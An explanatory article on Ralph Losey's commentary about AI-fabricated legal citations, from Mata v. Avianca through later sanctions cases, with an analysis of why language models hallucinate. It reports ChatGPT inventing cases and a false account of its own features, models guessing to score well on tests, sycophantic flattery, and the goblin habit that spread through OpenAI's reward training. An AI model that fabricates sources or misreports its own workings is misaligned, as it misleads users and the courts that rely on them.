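# Ralph Losey on Fabricated Case Citations after Mata v. Avianca

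## Ralph Losey and the invented cases in Mata v. Avianca

Ralph Losey is an American lawyer who spent much of his career on electronic discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side searches its emails and files for relevant evidence and hands it over. He started his blog on the subject, e-Discovery Team, in 2006. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he has written more than 150 articles on generative AI and related topics, including lawyers who file court papers citing cases that an AI program made up. The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca, a New York injury suit in which a federal judge penalized two lawyers and their firm in June 2023.

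On the biographical page of e-Discovery Team, Losey describes himself as lead technical counsel in Da Silva Moore, the 2012 case in which a court first approved predictive coding, a method where lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant and software uses those marks to sort the rest. He was a partner in a large national firm from 2010 to 2021, then joined his son's firm, and retired from practice in 2026. He now runs Losey AI, LLC, which offers courses on AI and on what he calls "Quantum Law", so he has a business interest in lawyers adopting AI. He also openly uses it himself. In an editor's note to a May 2026 article, EDRM, an e-discovery organization that republishes his work, said he produced both the writing and the pictures with ChatGPT 5.5.

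*The Goblin in the Machine* (Losey, 2026) defines two key technical terms. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is trained "to predict and generate language". A hallucination, which others call a confabulation, is output that is plausible but false, and Losey's examples include fake cases and invented quotations. A fabricated citation, the form of hallucination that gets lawyers into trouble, is a reference to a court decision that does not exist or a quotation that the cited decision does not contain.

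Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a paper to a federal court certifies, after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law supports its legal claims or that there is a serious argument for changing the law. Signing counts as presenting, and so does "later advocating" a paper already on file, a provision that mattered a good deal in Mata. A judge who finds a violation may impose a sanction, from a reprimand to a fine.

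### What happened in Mata

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York in 2019. Avianca had the suit moved to federal court and in January 2023 asked the court to dismiss it. Avianca argued that Mata had missed the two-year deadline for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyers wanted to reply that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that deadline, and they needed precedents to support the argument.

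Judge Kevin Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, set out how the lawyers got the invented cases. Steven Schwartz, who did all the substantive work, had about thirty years' experience in litigation, by his own account only in state courts. He was not admitted to practice in that federal district, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers. The firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases. Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and took to be "like a super search engine". His first prompt told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit, and the answer contained no case law. He then asked for cases with prompts such as "show me more cases", and ChatGPT generated descriptions of decisions that no court had issued.

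LoDuca filed the result on March 1, 2023, declaring under penalty of perjury that it was true. He had checked it for flow and grammar but had not read any of the cases it cited. On March 15 Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cited cases, and listed seven of them. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but neither man withdrew or explained the filing. Castel searched for the cases himself, could not find several, and on April 11 and 12 ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions.

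The lawyers responded on April 25 with an affidavit that Schwartz had drafted for LoDuca to swear. Schwartz attached what looked like all or part of the text of eight of the nine decisions, six of which were invented. Castel examined "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", which had the longest discussion of the time-limit question, and called its legal analysis "gibberish". It begins as Susan Varghese's claim over a death but becomes Anish Varghese's claim over a flight he missed because of overbooking. His bankruptcy changes from one chapter of the bankruptcy code to another without explanation, and the text stops before any conclusion. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided the case confirmed that the decision was not authentic. Another of the six, "Petersen v. Iran Air", cites itself as precedent.

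"Varghese" also cites some real decisions, with correct names and reference numbers, that don't contain the quoted words or have nothing to do with the point they are cited for. A reader who checked only that those cases existed would have missed these errors.

On May 4 Castel ordered LoDuca to show cause why he should not be sanctioned. Schwartz did not admit that the cases came from ChatGPT until May 25, ten weeks after Avianca's challenge. He attached screenshots in which he had asked the program whether they were real. Castel extended the order to Schwartz and the firm, held a hearing on June 8, and on June 22, 2023 imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and the firm. He also required them to send a letter and a copy of the sanctions order to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

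Castel kept the sum small for several reasons. He accepted that the lawyers were sorry and had not acted for money, and he considered the publicity they had already suffered. Avianca had not asked for its legal fees, and the firm had arranged training. Castel judged $5,000 enough to deter both these lawyers and others.

### Bad faith, and the use of AI

The penalty required bad faith, not just carelessness, because Castel raised the matter himself and the appeals court above him sets that standard for such cases. When an opponent asks for Rule 11 sanctions, the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, and after that unreasonable conduct is enough. There is no such grace period when a judge acts unprompted. Bad faith means knowing misconduct, or being aware that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirming it.

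Castel assessed the two men separately. He wrote that "poor and sloppy research" by Schwartz would have been merely unreasonable. But Schwartz had looked for the full text of "Varghese", failed to find it, and not disclosed this in the April affidavit. He knew how to check a case, since he had confirmed two of ChatGPT's citations in the firm's own research service. He later told the court that ChatGPT had "supplemented" his research, when it had been the only source of his substantive arguments. LoDuca's bad faith began earlier, with the March 1 filing, because he had signed it without any inquiry. He then swore to the April affidavit with no basis for doing so, and obtained extra time for it by claiming to be on vacation when it was Schwartz who was away.

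Most of this concerns how the lawyers behaved once people started asking questions. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted what they had done after Avianca's reply or after his April orders. He might well have criticized them anyway, but he probably could not have found that Schwartz acted in bad faith.

Castel began by listing the help that good lawyers properly use, from law students to research databases, and added that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool. His decision was therefore not a ruling against AI, though his statement covers only reliable tools, and he did not discuss which ones qualify. Whatever tool they use, lawyers remain responsible for checking what they submit to the court.

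### When Losey wrote about it

On December 29, 2022, two months before LoDuca's filing, Losey published a test of OpenAI's GPT software on the top five cases of the year. In the title, he warned of "Major Flaws" in its use for legal research and analysis. He has since added a note to the list of his writings on e-Discovery Team that some of his assumptions in the article were wrong, without identifying them. The test shows that he was warning lawyers early, but it doesn't establish that he foresaw Mata in particular. In the title of a May 9, 2023 post, he also warned readers to beware of ChatGPT's "Deceptive Intelligence".

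Mata reached the general press at the end of that month. eDiscovery Today, another blog in Losey's field, covered it at once. Its article *Lawyer Used Fake ChatGPT Generated Case Citations* (2023) appeared on May 30 and opens with the remark that it "was bound to happen". Losey's post that day reviewed the ChatGPT app for the iPhone. None of the 55 titles on his list of 2023 articles refers to Mata. His article dated June 23, the day after the sanctions order, is about a McKinsey economic forecast.

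Losey was still writing about hallucination, however. On May 31, in *Either ChatGPT-4 just Hallucinated on me again*, Losey (2023) described asking ChatGPT why it would no longer split a long answer over several messages. It replied that OpenAI had dropped the feature and said it would pass on his feedback. He suspected that the whole explanation was invented, and told readers neither to fear nor to trust such programs, but to "verify".

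In *News Flash*, published on June 8, the day of the Mata hearing, Losey (2023) reported a libel suit by Mark Walters against OpenAI. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit, and it had instead produced a fictitious one, complete with a case number, in which Walters was accused of fraud. Before publishing, Losey emailed Walters's lawyer to confirm that the libel suit was real, got a copy of the complaint, and checked that the lawyer was a member of the Georgia bar. This is a good example of the checking that Schwartz and LoDuca had skipped, though Losey did not draw the comparison.

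Five weeks later, on July 12, Losey (2023) recommended in *Creativity and How Anyone Can Adjust ChatGPT's Creativity Settings* that lawyers turn down the setting that controls how random the program's word choices are, and check its work regardless. He does not mention Mata in any of these three posts. The reason is unclear, but he may have thought the story was already well covered, or been more interested in other limits of the software. In the outline of his June 6 webinar, published by JD Supra (2023), the drawback for legal work that he put in capital letters was ChatGPT's short memory, which he measured at 12 pages.

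In *Exclusive Report*, a later comic article from October 2023, Losey promised new appellate opinions on "Artificial Intelligence and Hallucinations". The hallucinations were those of people who had sued without a lawyer, one of whom alleged that a chip in his brain had turned him into an android slave. The three opinions have nothing to do with fabricated citations, so the article does not supply the missing commentary.

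The first title in Losey's list that clearly concerns lawyers facing sanctions over AI is dated July 30, 2024, thirteen months after Castel's order, and deals with a later case, Iovino. Losey (2025) uses Mata as the opening example in *Cross-Examine Your AI*, dated December 17, 2025, and sums up the case this way: "The judge did not blame the machine. The judge blamed the lawyer." He also calls it the first case of its type, which fits Castel's description of the circumstances as unprecedented.

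Losey's summary is correct but incomplete. It describes one lawyer submitting one brief and leaves out the ten weeks in which two lawyers stood by it. Someone who knew the case only from Losey would think the whole offense was pasting in unchecked output. Signing without any inquiry was an act of bad faith by LoDuca, but Schwartz's bad faith depended on the silence and misleading statements that followed.

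### From one case to more than a thousand

In the same article, Losey put the number of similar decisions worldwide at "almost seven hundred". He took the figure from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French legal scholar Damien Charlotin. Charlotin's count has since reached 1,312. Castel's $5,000 penalty may have had some deterrent effect, but it did not stop the problem from spreading.

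Charlotin's total counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He generally excludes mere accusations, but uses his own judgment to include some decisions in which AI use was alleged and never confirmed. The total omits fabricated citations that nobody noticed or that the judge did not mention. He also adds older decisions as he learns of them, so part of any increase may come from better reporting. Because nobody knows how many filings lawyers now prepare with AI, the total cannot show whether the error is becoming more or less common per filing.

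Not all of these cases involve lawyers, although Losey writes that "the pattern is the same" and describes it as a lawyer treating AI's untested opinion as ready for court. In eighteen consecutive entries from late April and early May 2025, Charlotin lists ten people who were representing themselves, seven lawyers and one prosecutor. Most of the ten received only a warning. The lawyers' outcomes varied much more. One in New York paid $1,000 after she admitted the error and took training, two large firms in California had to pay a total of $31,100, and a Florida lawyer lost the right to practice in his federal district for a year.

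## Why language models invent citations, in Losey's account

Losey gave his fullest explanation of hallucination in *The Goblin in the Machine*, in May 2026. In the first stage of training, he says, a model can become very good at predicting text without anyone checking whether its sentences are true. Such models, he writes, "are not born as truth engines". Developers then train the model further to make its answers helpful, accurate and safe, partly by rewarding answers that score well or that people prefer. Losey thinks this training can go wrong because an answer that merely sounds good may earn the same reward as a correct one.

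He adds several more causes. Many of the tests that developers use to compare models count only right answers, so a model scores better by guessing than by answering "I don't know". Those words seldom appear in text from the internet, so a model has few examples to imitate. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, also leads it to make up an answer that "it infers the user wants".

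In December 2025 Losey had also put some of the blame on the person asking. He wrote that people who ask vague questions and reward polish will get polished answers "whether they are correct or not". Schwartz's one-sided prompts in Mata fit this description fairly well. The useful reply would have been that ChatGPT had no cases to offer, but on Losey's account very little in its training favored that reply.

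### The goblins in Codex

Losey built his May 2026 article around an odd episode at OpenAI. On April 28, the AI blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted a line from the standing instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The line forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The line appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*.

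The next day OpenAI (2026) explained why in *Where the goblins came from*. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. This did not especially alarm staff, but they looked for the source after GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

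The cause was a reward used in training, in which a scoring system grades the model's outputs and the model becomes more likely to produce whatever scores well. OpenAI compared pairs of outputs for the same task, one with creature words and one without. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favored the outputs with creature words.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but goblins also became more common without it, at nearly the same relative rate. One likely reason is that later training reused the model's own outputs as examples, which would have strengthened the habit each time. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the Codex instruction was meant to suppress a habit the model had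 already acquired.

Losey gets the main points of this right, but he calls the Nerdy personality shy and introverted. OpenAI's prompt for it describes a playful mentor, "passionately enthusiastic" about truth and critical thinking. Quoting the prompt would have helped his case, since it shows that OpenAI was trying to encourage a love of truth when it ended up with mentions of goblins. He also faults the company's staff for poor supervision.

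He sees the same logic behind hallucination. Training rewarded playful metaphors, so the model produced more of them, and if training rewards giving an answer, the model will give one even without any basis for it. The comparison is helpful but looser than he makes it. With the goblins, OpenAI found a specific reward that scored the unwanted words higher. On hallucination, Losey relies on OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which describes a less direct pressure. Developers watch the scoreboards and build models that do well on them. OpenAI concedes there that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

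Losey considers a false citation more dangerous than a goblin because it looks normal. A reader who finds a stray pigeon in a legal memo knows that something has gone wrong, but an invented case reads like a real one and seems "ready to file". This happened in Mata, where LoDuca read the filing for flow and grammar and noticed nothing wrong. Still, an invented case is one of the easier errors to catch once somebody looks it up. Losey expects most serious failures to be subtler, such as a misstated ruling or a missing exception, which a search for the case name would not reveal.

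### Why guessing pays

A test that counts only right answers can reward guessing. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others right. If it guesses on those 40, it can expect 10 more right answers and 30 wrong ones, for a score of 70. If it answers "I don't know" to all 40 instead, it scores only 60, even though it gives no wrong answers.

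If each error loses a point, the guesser's score falls to 40 and the cautious model's stays at 60. More generally, if an error loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty, a guess with any chance of being right is worth making. With a penalty of one point, the model should guess only when it is more than 50% sure. If guesses succeed a quarter of the time, a penalty of a third of a point gives the two models equal scores.

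OpenAI published real results of this kind for two of its small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column of the table shows the scores for both pairs after the one-point penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if errors are free | Score if each error costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser (example) | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Cautious model (example) | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
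| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 |

On accuracy alone the older o4-mini wins by two points, with almost three times as many errors.

Losey reports this argument faithfully. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind the blog post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They added an experiment with four leading models of late 2025 in a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and withheld its answer if the two attempts disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also lost accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method even though it worked. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, fell from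 49% to 42%, but its average score per question rose from 0.05 to 0.28 when a point was taken off for each error.

It is harder to know how much developers act on such scores. OpenAI released the more cautious of its two small models even though it did slightly worse on SimpleQA. Three of the 2025 paper's four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote it, and the company has an interest in attributing the problem to scoring habits that the whole field shares. Still, the general idea is not unique to OpenAI. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a paper on measuring how unsure a model is, describes as commonly cited a similar explanation that training rewards fluent answers more than declining to answer when unsure.

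### Why a model that can spell invents cases

Losey does not explain why hallucination affects some kinds of fact much more than others. For example, models rarely misspell words, but they do make up court decisions. Kalai and colleagues trace the difference to the first stage of training, before reward-based training begins.

Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. Take a mixture of statements, half of them true and half randomly chosen false ones, and use the model to sort them: if it gives a statement a probability above a certain threshold, count that as a vote for "true". The authors show that

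$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{sorting error} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The error rate is how often the model writes something false, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements it could write. δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. Both subtracted terms are usually small, because false statements can far outnumber valid ones (a birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one) and ordinary training pushes δ toward zero. So if a model can't tell true statements of some kind from false ones, it will also write false ones. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but a stranger's birthday doesn't.

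For facts like birthdays, the paper also estimates how often a model should be wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. This holds even if the training text contains no errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory doesn't involve truth at all, because it defines a "fact" as a statement that belongs to the body of documents the model learns from. That is close to Losey's remark about truth engines.

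Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent citations because a neural network is a poor way to store exact titles, compared with a database. They don't attribute the errors simply to each case being a rare fact. Authors publicize their work, so most books and articles are mentioned in many places, and by this reasoning a model should get references right. References have nevertheless been a prominent source of hallucinations.

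Both explanations concern books and articles, but they could also apply to case law. Later opinions cite a landmark case repeatedly, while a routine trial-court ruling may appear only once or twice. A model easily learns the format of legal citations because it is so regular. Which party names go with which volume and page is more like a birthday, an arbitrary fact that the model can't work out from a pattern. A model that has learned the format but not the particular case can produce a correctly formatted citation that matches no real case.

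### "I don't know" and sycophancy

The weakest step in Losey's account concerns "I don't know". In December 2025 he wrote that the original training data from the internet "never said" it. By May 2026 he had softened this to "not much of that", but added that a model could have learned to say it in training and did not. Models do say it, though not often enough. For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the SimpleQA questions. OpenAI had earlier reported in *Introducing SimpleQA* that two of its early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined more often than GPT-4o did.

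Kalai and colleagues' analysis shows that removing errors from the training text and adding plenty of examples of "I don't know" would not prevent most hallucinations either.

Sycophancy also matters less than Losey suggests. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates, none of which the user was hoping for. Sycophancy better explains why the false answers a lawyer gets help his side. Even then, models don't always give way when users disagree with them. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, 2026) describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged answers they thought were wrong. The harder they pushed, the more the model tried to persuade them, sometimes with flattery.

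Losey calls hallucination "a structural limitation of current LLM technology" and cites warnings from Anthropic and Google to show that the problem is not limited to OpenAI. OpenAI maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. This is right in principle, and it conflicts with Losey's view less than it seems to, since he is speaking only of current technology. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers from a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". Such a program would never hallucinate, but it would be little help in writing a brief. Letting a model search for documents before it answers also reduces errors, although the usual tests still reward a guess when the search finds nothing.

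### His earlier explanations

Losey came to the argument about incentives fairly late. In July 2023 he described hallucination as a drawback that came with creativity. He was following Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said a month earlier that a system that only stated what it was sure of would lose some creativity. Losey told lawyers to lower the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word. He gave ChatGPT's default as 0.7 and recommended 0.2 or even zero for legal work.

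This is partly right, and Kalai and colleagues mention randomness among the causes that other researchers have identified. But if a model doesn't have the right answer, a temperature of zero only makes it give its most likely wrong answer more consistently. Losey's demonstration also did not test accuracy. He asked ChatGPT to define creativity at temperatures from 0 to 2, typing each number into his message, and got increasingly florid prose. Typing a number into a chat does not change the temperature, so the model was probably imitating the style that the number suggested.

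By the spring of 2024, Losey was comparing the models to parrots, writing in *Stochastic Parrots* (2024) that they "parrot back" human word patterns "with no actual understanding". He took the image from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. A week later, in *Navigating the High Seas of AI* (2024), he again called it a good description, but his main concern there was bias. The image does not fully explain fabricated citations, because a program that only repeated accurate text word for word would never invent a case. Models invent cases by producing new sentences that resemble the old ones.

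In *Evidence that AI Expert Panels Could Soon Replace Human Panelists* (May 2024), Losey had ChatGPT play a panel of five experts and asked them what causes hallucinations. They blamed flawed training data and confusion between correlation and causation, and the panel's "Child Prodigy" compared AI to "a very smart parrot". Losey said he had learned a lot from ChatGPT's answers. The panel's machine learning developer recommended training on human feedback to help a model tell plausible statements from implausible ones. Two years later, Losey warned that a model's later training can teach it to give answers that sound right instead of answers that are right.

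## Why Losey holds the lawyer responsible

Losey argues that none of these causes excuses a lawyer who files an invented case. He gave his reasons in *Another AI Hallucination Case with Sanctions Threatened Because of ‘All-Too-Human’ Mistakes* (Losey, 2024), while the lawyers in a Virginia whistleblower suit, Iovino v. Michael Stapleton Associates, were waiting to learn whether a judge would punish them.

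Karen Iovino, a veterinarian, alleged that a company that trains bomb-detecting dogs for the State Department fired her for reporting mismanagement and mistreatment of the dogs. By 2024 the two sides disagreed about whether she had to follow the State Department's rules on testimony before her lawyers could question six current or former employees under oath. A magistrate judge, who handles preliminary disputes, sided with the company, and Iovino's lawyers filed objections to the ruling on June 7.

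The district judge, Thomas Cullen, could not find two of the cases the brief cited, United Therapeutics v. Watson Laboratories and United States v. Mosby. The brief also attributed quotations to two real decisions that do not contain them, "decided by necessary implication" to Graves v. Lioi and "make a mockery of the law" to Bostock v. Clayton County, a 2020 Supreme Court decision. It relied heavily on Menocal, but the citation it gave led to an earlier decision in the same lawsuit on a different subject.

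The company had already pointed out these errors and attributed them to "ChatGPT run amok". It did "not presume" that they were intentional, according to the Virginia Rocket Docket Blog's *Attorneys Face Potential Sanctions for Alleged Misuse of AI* (2024). Iovino's lawyers later sent the court new precedents but did not respond to the charge, a silence Cullen called "deafening". On July 24 he gave them 21 days to show cause why he should not sanction them, refer them to their state bars, or both.

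Losey thought lawyers could easily avoid the problem. If they read the cases an AI cites and check the quotations before filing, he wrote, they will not face Rule 11 sanctions, however much the AI hallucinates. He said lawyers who get caught should admit the error at once, and he mocked the silence in Iovino as an "ostrich strategy". In his view, blaming the program "almost never works, nor should it", because the duty of diligence and competence belongs to the lawyer. Blaming AI is no better an excuse than blaming a secretary, a paralegal or an associate. A month earlier, he and Ralph Artigliere, a retired Florida judge, had made the same point in the title of a course for Florida lawyers, "My AI Did It!" Is No Excuse for Unethical or Unprofessional Conduct.

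Thad Guyer, who wrote and signed the objections, told Reuters he had a right to rely on AI as he would on a law student, without "visual inspection" by the person signing. Losey asked readers to predict how that defense would turn out.

### The lawyers' defense

Guyer and Adams (2024), in *Response to Order to Show Cause*, denied that they had cited any fictitious case. United Therapeutics is a 2016 Massachusetts decision, which the brief had cited as a 2017 decision from Virginia. Mosby is a 2022 Maryland decision that the brief had dated to 2021. They said the two quotations stated the law correctly, although the wording was wrong. They had found no earlier AI case that was decided on mistakes in citing real decisions.

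They also set Guyer apart from lawyers who simply trusted a consumer chatbot. He paid for several AI services as well as Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, and used them to check one another.

They argued that Rule 11 exists to deter baseless filings, and that before ChatGPT courts hardly ever used it to punish misquotation. They cited a 2009 ruling by the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, which held that an "isolated, inadvertent error" does not justify sanctions. The same court judges a lawyer's conduct as of the moment of signing, so they argued that nothing Guyer failed to do afterwards could create a violation.

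Guyer and Adams explained the silence by saying that nobody had read the company's brief. The rules did not provide for a reply, so reading it did not seem urgent. Guyer had emailed it to six lawyers, assuming at least one of them would read it, while they assumed he would. Guyer and Adams thought the company's lawyers should have called or emailed before going to the judge, in the spirit of Rule 11's 21-day grace period, which most federal judges in a 2005 survey supported.

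Finally, they argued that checking by software can be enough. Rule 11 requires an inquiry but does not specify how a lawyer must conduct it. Judges rely on clerks, and some lawyers read only the headnotes, the short summaries that publishers print above a decision. Software that compares a citation with several databases may catch more than a tired human reader does.

This is a serious argument, but the facts of the case support it poorly. In *Declaration of Thad M. Guyer*, Guyer (2024) swore that the wrong citations came from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and that a Lexis tool then marked both cases as not found. He searched for the cases by name, found decisions with those names, and left the wrong citations in the brief despite the tool's warning.

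The errors went beyond dates and reference numbers. The brief said that Mosby had rejected a government agency's attempt to screen subpoenas. Guyer conceded that Mosby had not done so, and that he should have cited another case, mentioned in Mosby, which supported him by analogy. The brief cited United Therapeutics for the test for overturning a magistrate judge's order, but the passage Guyer relied on in his declaration concerns a subpoena in a patent dispute. A matching name does not prove that the model drew on the right case, since it could just as easily have attached a familiar name to a legal point that needed support. Guyer also volunteered seven more passages with false quotations, all from Menocal. He did not routinely check quotations unless they struck him as unusual.

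The response also weakens its own case for paid tools by quoting a study that found hallucinations "between 17% and 33% of the time" in AI research products from Westlaw and Lexis.

The figure comes from Jessica Gunder's 2024 law review article *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI*, which both sides cite. In the passages Guyer and Adams quote, Gunder writes that judges quite often excuse poor legal research, and that sanctions are much more likely when a lawyer deliberately hides a controlling precedent, repeats an error after a warning or misrepresents what a case decided. Guyer and Adams treat this as a reason for leniency. It could equally mean that Rule 11 is too weak to deter careless lawyers, and Losey seems to have read her that way. He wrote that the rule is "not so easily circumvented" and cited her article with "But See", the signal lawyers use for a source that supports the opposite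 view.

### How the court ruled

Cullen declined to impose any sanction in an oral ruling on October 9, 2024, which *Federal Judge in Virginia Declines To Sanction Lawyer* describes in detail from the transcript. He called the errors an "honest mistake" and AI "the new normal" in legal practice. He gave Guyer credit for taking sole responsibility and for reporting errors that the court and the company had both missed. Guyer and the whistleblower group he worked with had also promised that a junior lawyer would check AI-assisted briefs by hand. Wolf (2025) reports in *Federal judge chooses not to sanction lawyer who admitted using AI* that Cullen also cited Guyer's "unblemished record".

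He was less happy with Guyer's comments to the press, which suggested that the court should have worked out the right citations itself. He sent the transcript to the bar authorities in Virginia and Oregon. A commentator at Above the Law, a legal news site, also doubted that the errors deserved a sanction, but thought they might be worse than wholly invented cases in that everyone involved could overlook them and they could end up in a judge's opinion.

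Losey's advice to own up was therefore sound, even though Guyer owned up late. But if Guyer's sworn account is true, Losey seems wrong to suggest that the lawyers were hiding from the problem. They had carelessly failed to read a brief, which is different from ignoring an accusation.

Losey hinted that the "visual inspection" defense would fail, and he was half right. Judge Cullen decided not to punish Guyer, but he did not accept that software can replace reading. He credited Guyer with admitting that he had not used the necessary safeguards, and said that lawyers who use AI must still take reasonable measures to ensure that their filings are accurate. Losey's post treats punishment as if it follows from responsibility, but in Iovino, Guyer was responsible for the brief and was not punished for it.

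### Park v. Kim and the duty to read

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, set a stricter standard in *Park v. Kim* (2024), holding that lawyers must at least read the decisions they rely on. The court could "think of no other way" to make sure that existing law supports their arguments. The ruling did not bind Cullen in Virginia, but it is hard to reconcile with Guyer's theory that software could do the checking for him.

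In Park v. Kim, the trial court dismissed Minhye Park's suit in August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT came out, because she had repeatedly defied orders to hand over evidence. More than a year later, her lawyer, Jae Lee, filed an appeal brief that cited only two court decisions, one of which did not exist.

When the court asked for a copy, Lee explained that she had searched for a case to support a point she thought uncontroversial, found none and turned to ChatGPT. She suggested that the court advise lawyers to be careful with the new technology. The judges replied that a licensed lawyer needs no special rule to know that her filings must be accurate. They upheld the dismissal because of the defied orders and separately referred Lee to the court's Grievance Panel for investigation. They also ordered her to give Park a copy of the ruling, translated into Korean if necessary. The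 case supports Losey's view that the lawyer is responsible, but it does not show that a client can lose a case because of a fake citation.

### How severe should the penalty be?

Artigliere, who taught the "My AI Did It!" course with Losey, has since argued that some judges go too far. *Reasonable or Overreach* (Artigliere and Hamilton, 2025) criticizes the sanctions in Johnson v. Dunn, an Alabama prison case from July 2025. A partner at a large firm had added five citations from ChatGPT to two routine motions without checking them, against the firm's policy. The lawyer who had written the first drafts signed the motions without checking the partner's additions. The head of their practice group had skimmed one of the motions. Neither man knew that the partner had used AI.

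All three lawyers admitted the errors, and the firm reviewed 2,400 citations in 330 other filings without finding another fake. Judge Anna Manasco still reprimanded them publicly, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also ordered them to send her decision to all their clients and colleagues, and to the opposing lawyers and judges in all their current cases. She found that lesser sanctions would not be a sufficient deterrent. Rule 11 does not cover motions about evidence-gathering, so she used the court's inherent power to punish misconduct. Using that power requires bad faith or something equivalent to it.

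Artigliere and Hamilton doubt that trusting an experienced partner's edits comes close to bad faith. They propose that judges weigh the harm done, each lawyer's own fault, how quickly and honestly the lawyers corrected the error, and whether a milder penalty would deter others. They compare Johnson with two other cases from 2025. In one, a bankruptcy judge in Illinois imposed a $5,500 fine and a training course. The other, Lacey v. State Farm, is the California case in which two large firms had to pay $31,100. The lawyers in Lacey corrected two citations the court had questioned but resubmitted the brief with the other fakes still in it. The retired judge handling the matter still chose not to punish or even name them individually.

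Their strongest evidence is this uneven treatment of similar conduct. Their argument about harm is weaker. They say the other side in Johnson lost little beyond the time it took to find the errors, but that was because it checked. A lawyer's penalty should not depend too heavily on how careful the opponent is.

They agree with Losey that a lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, and they tell lawyers to open and read every case. Losey's post does not propose a scale of penalties, so it doesn't commit him to defending Manasco's. His comparison with a secretary or an associate only partly fits Johnson, because those people work for the lawyer, while the man who signed these motions had relied on a partner. By Losey's reasoning he is still responsible for what he signed, but the practice group leader's responsibility is less clear.

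### Have judges become stricter?

Guyer could fairly say in 2024 that the technology was new, but that excuse was weaker a year later. By late December 2025, about 90% of the decisions in Charlotin's database dated from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

One of the harshest outcomes came in Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a New York dispute over toys. Judge Katherine Polk Failla, in *Opinion and Order*, entered a default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a ruling on the merits. In June 2025 its lawyer, Steven Feldman, had filed a brief that cited at least thirteen nonexistent cases. In his answer to the show-cause order, he compared himself to the scribes of ancient Assyria and misattributed to Mata a quotation from a law firm's website. He then submitted another brief that cited a nonexistent case.

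Feldman had also relied on software to check his work. He told Failla that he had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review, which he thought had introduced the errors. Failla did not believe him and concluded that AI had invented the cases in the first place. Feldman admitted that he had never fully checked the citations himself. According to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes*, he had blamed "sophisticated AI hallucination mechanisms", which is very close to the excuse in the title of Losey's course.

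The case also shows a limit of the idea, shared by Guyer and Artigliere, that opposing lawyers should raise errors privately first. A private warning gives a lawyer the chance to correct an error, but it only helps if he takes it. Another defendant's lawyer emailed Feldman a list of the errors and gave him a deadline, then an extra day. Feldman asked him to check the replacement brief and falsely said that he had already told the court.

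The default judgment was against Feldman's client, Affable. Failla wrote that a court should end a case this way only in extreme circumstances. Losey's principle explains why Feldman had to answer for his filings, but not why Affable should lose its case because of them. The same problem arose in Lacey, where the client, through no fault of her own, did not get the evidence she had asked for.

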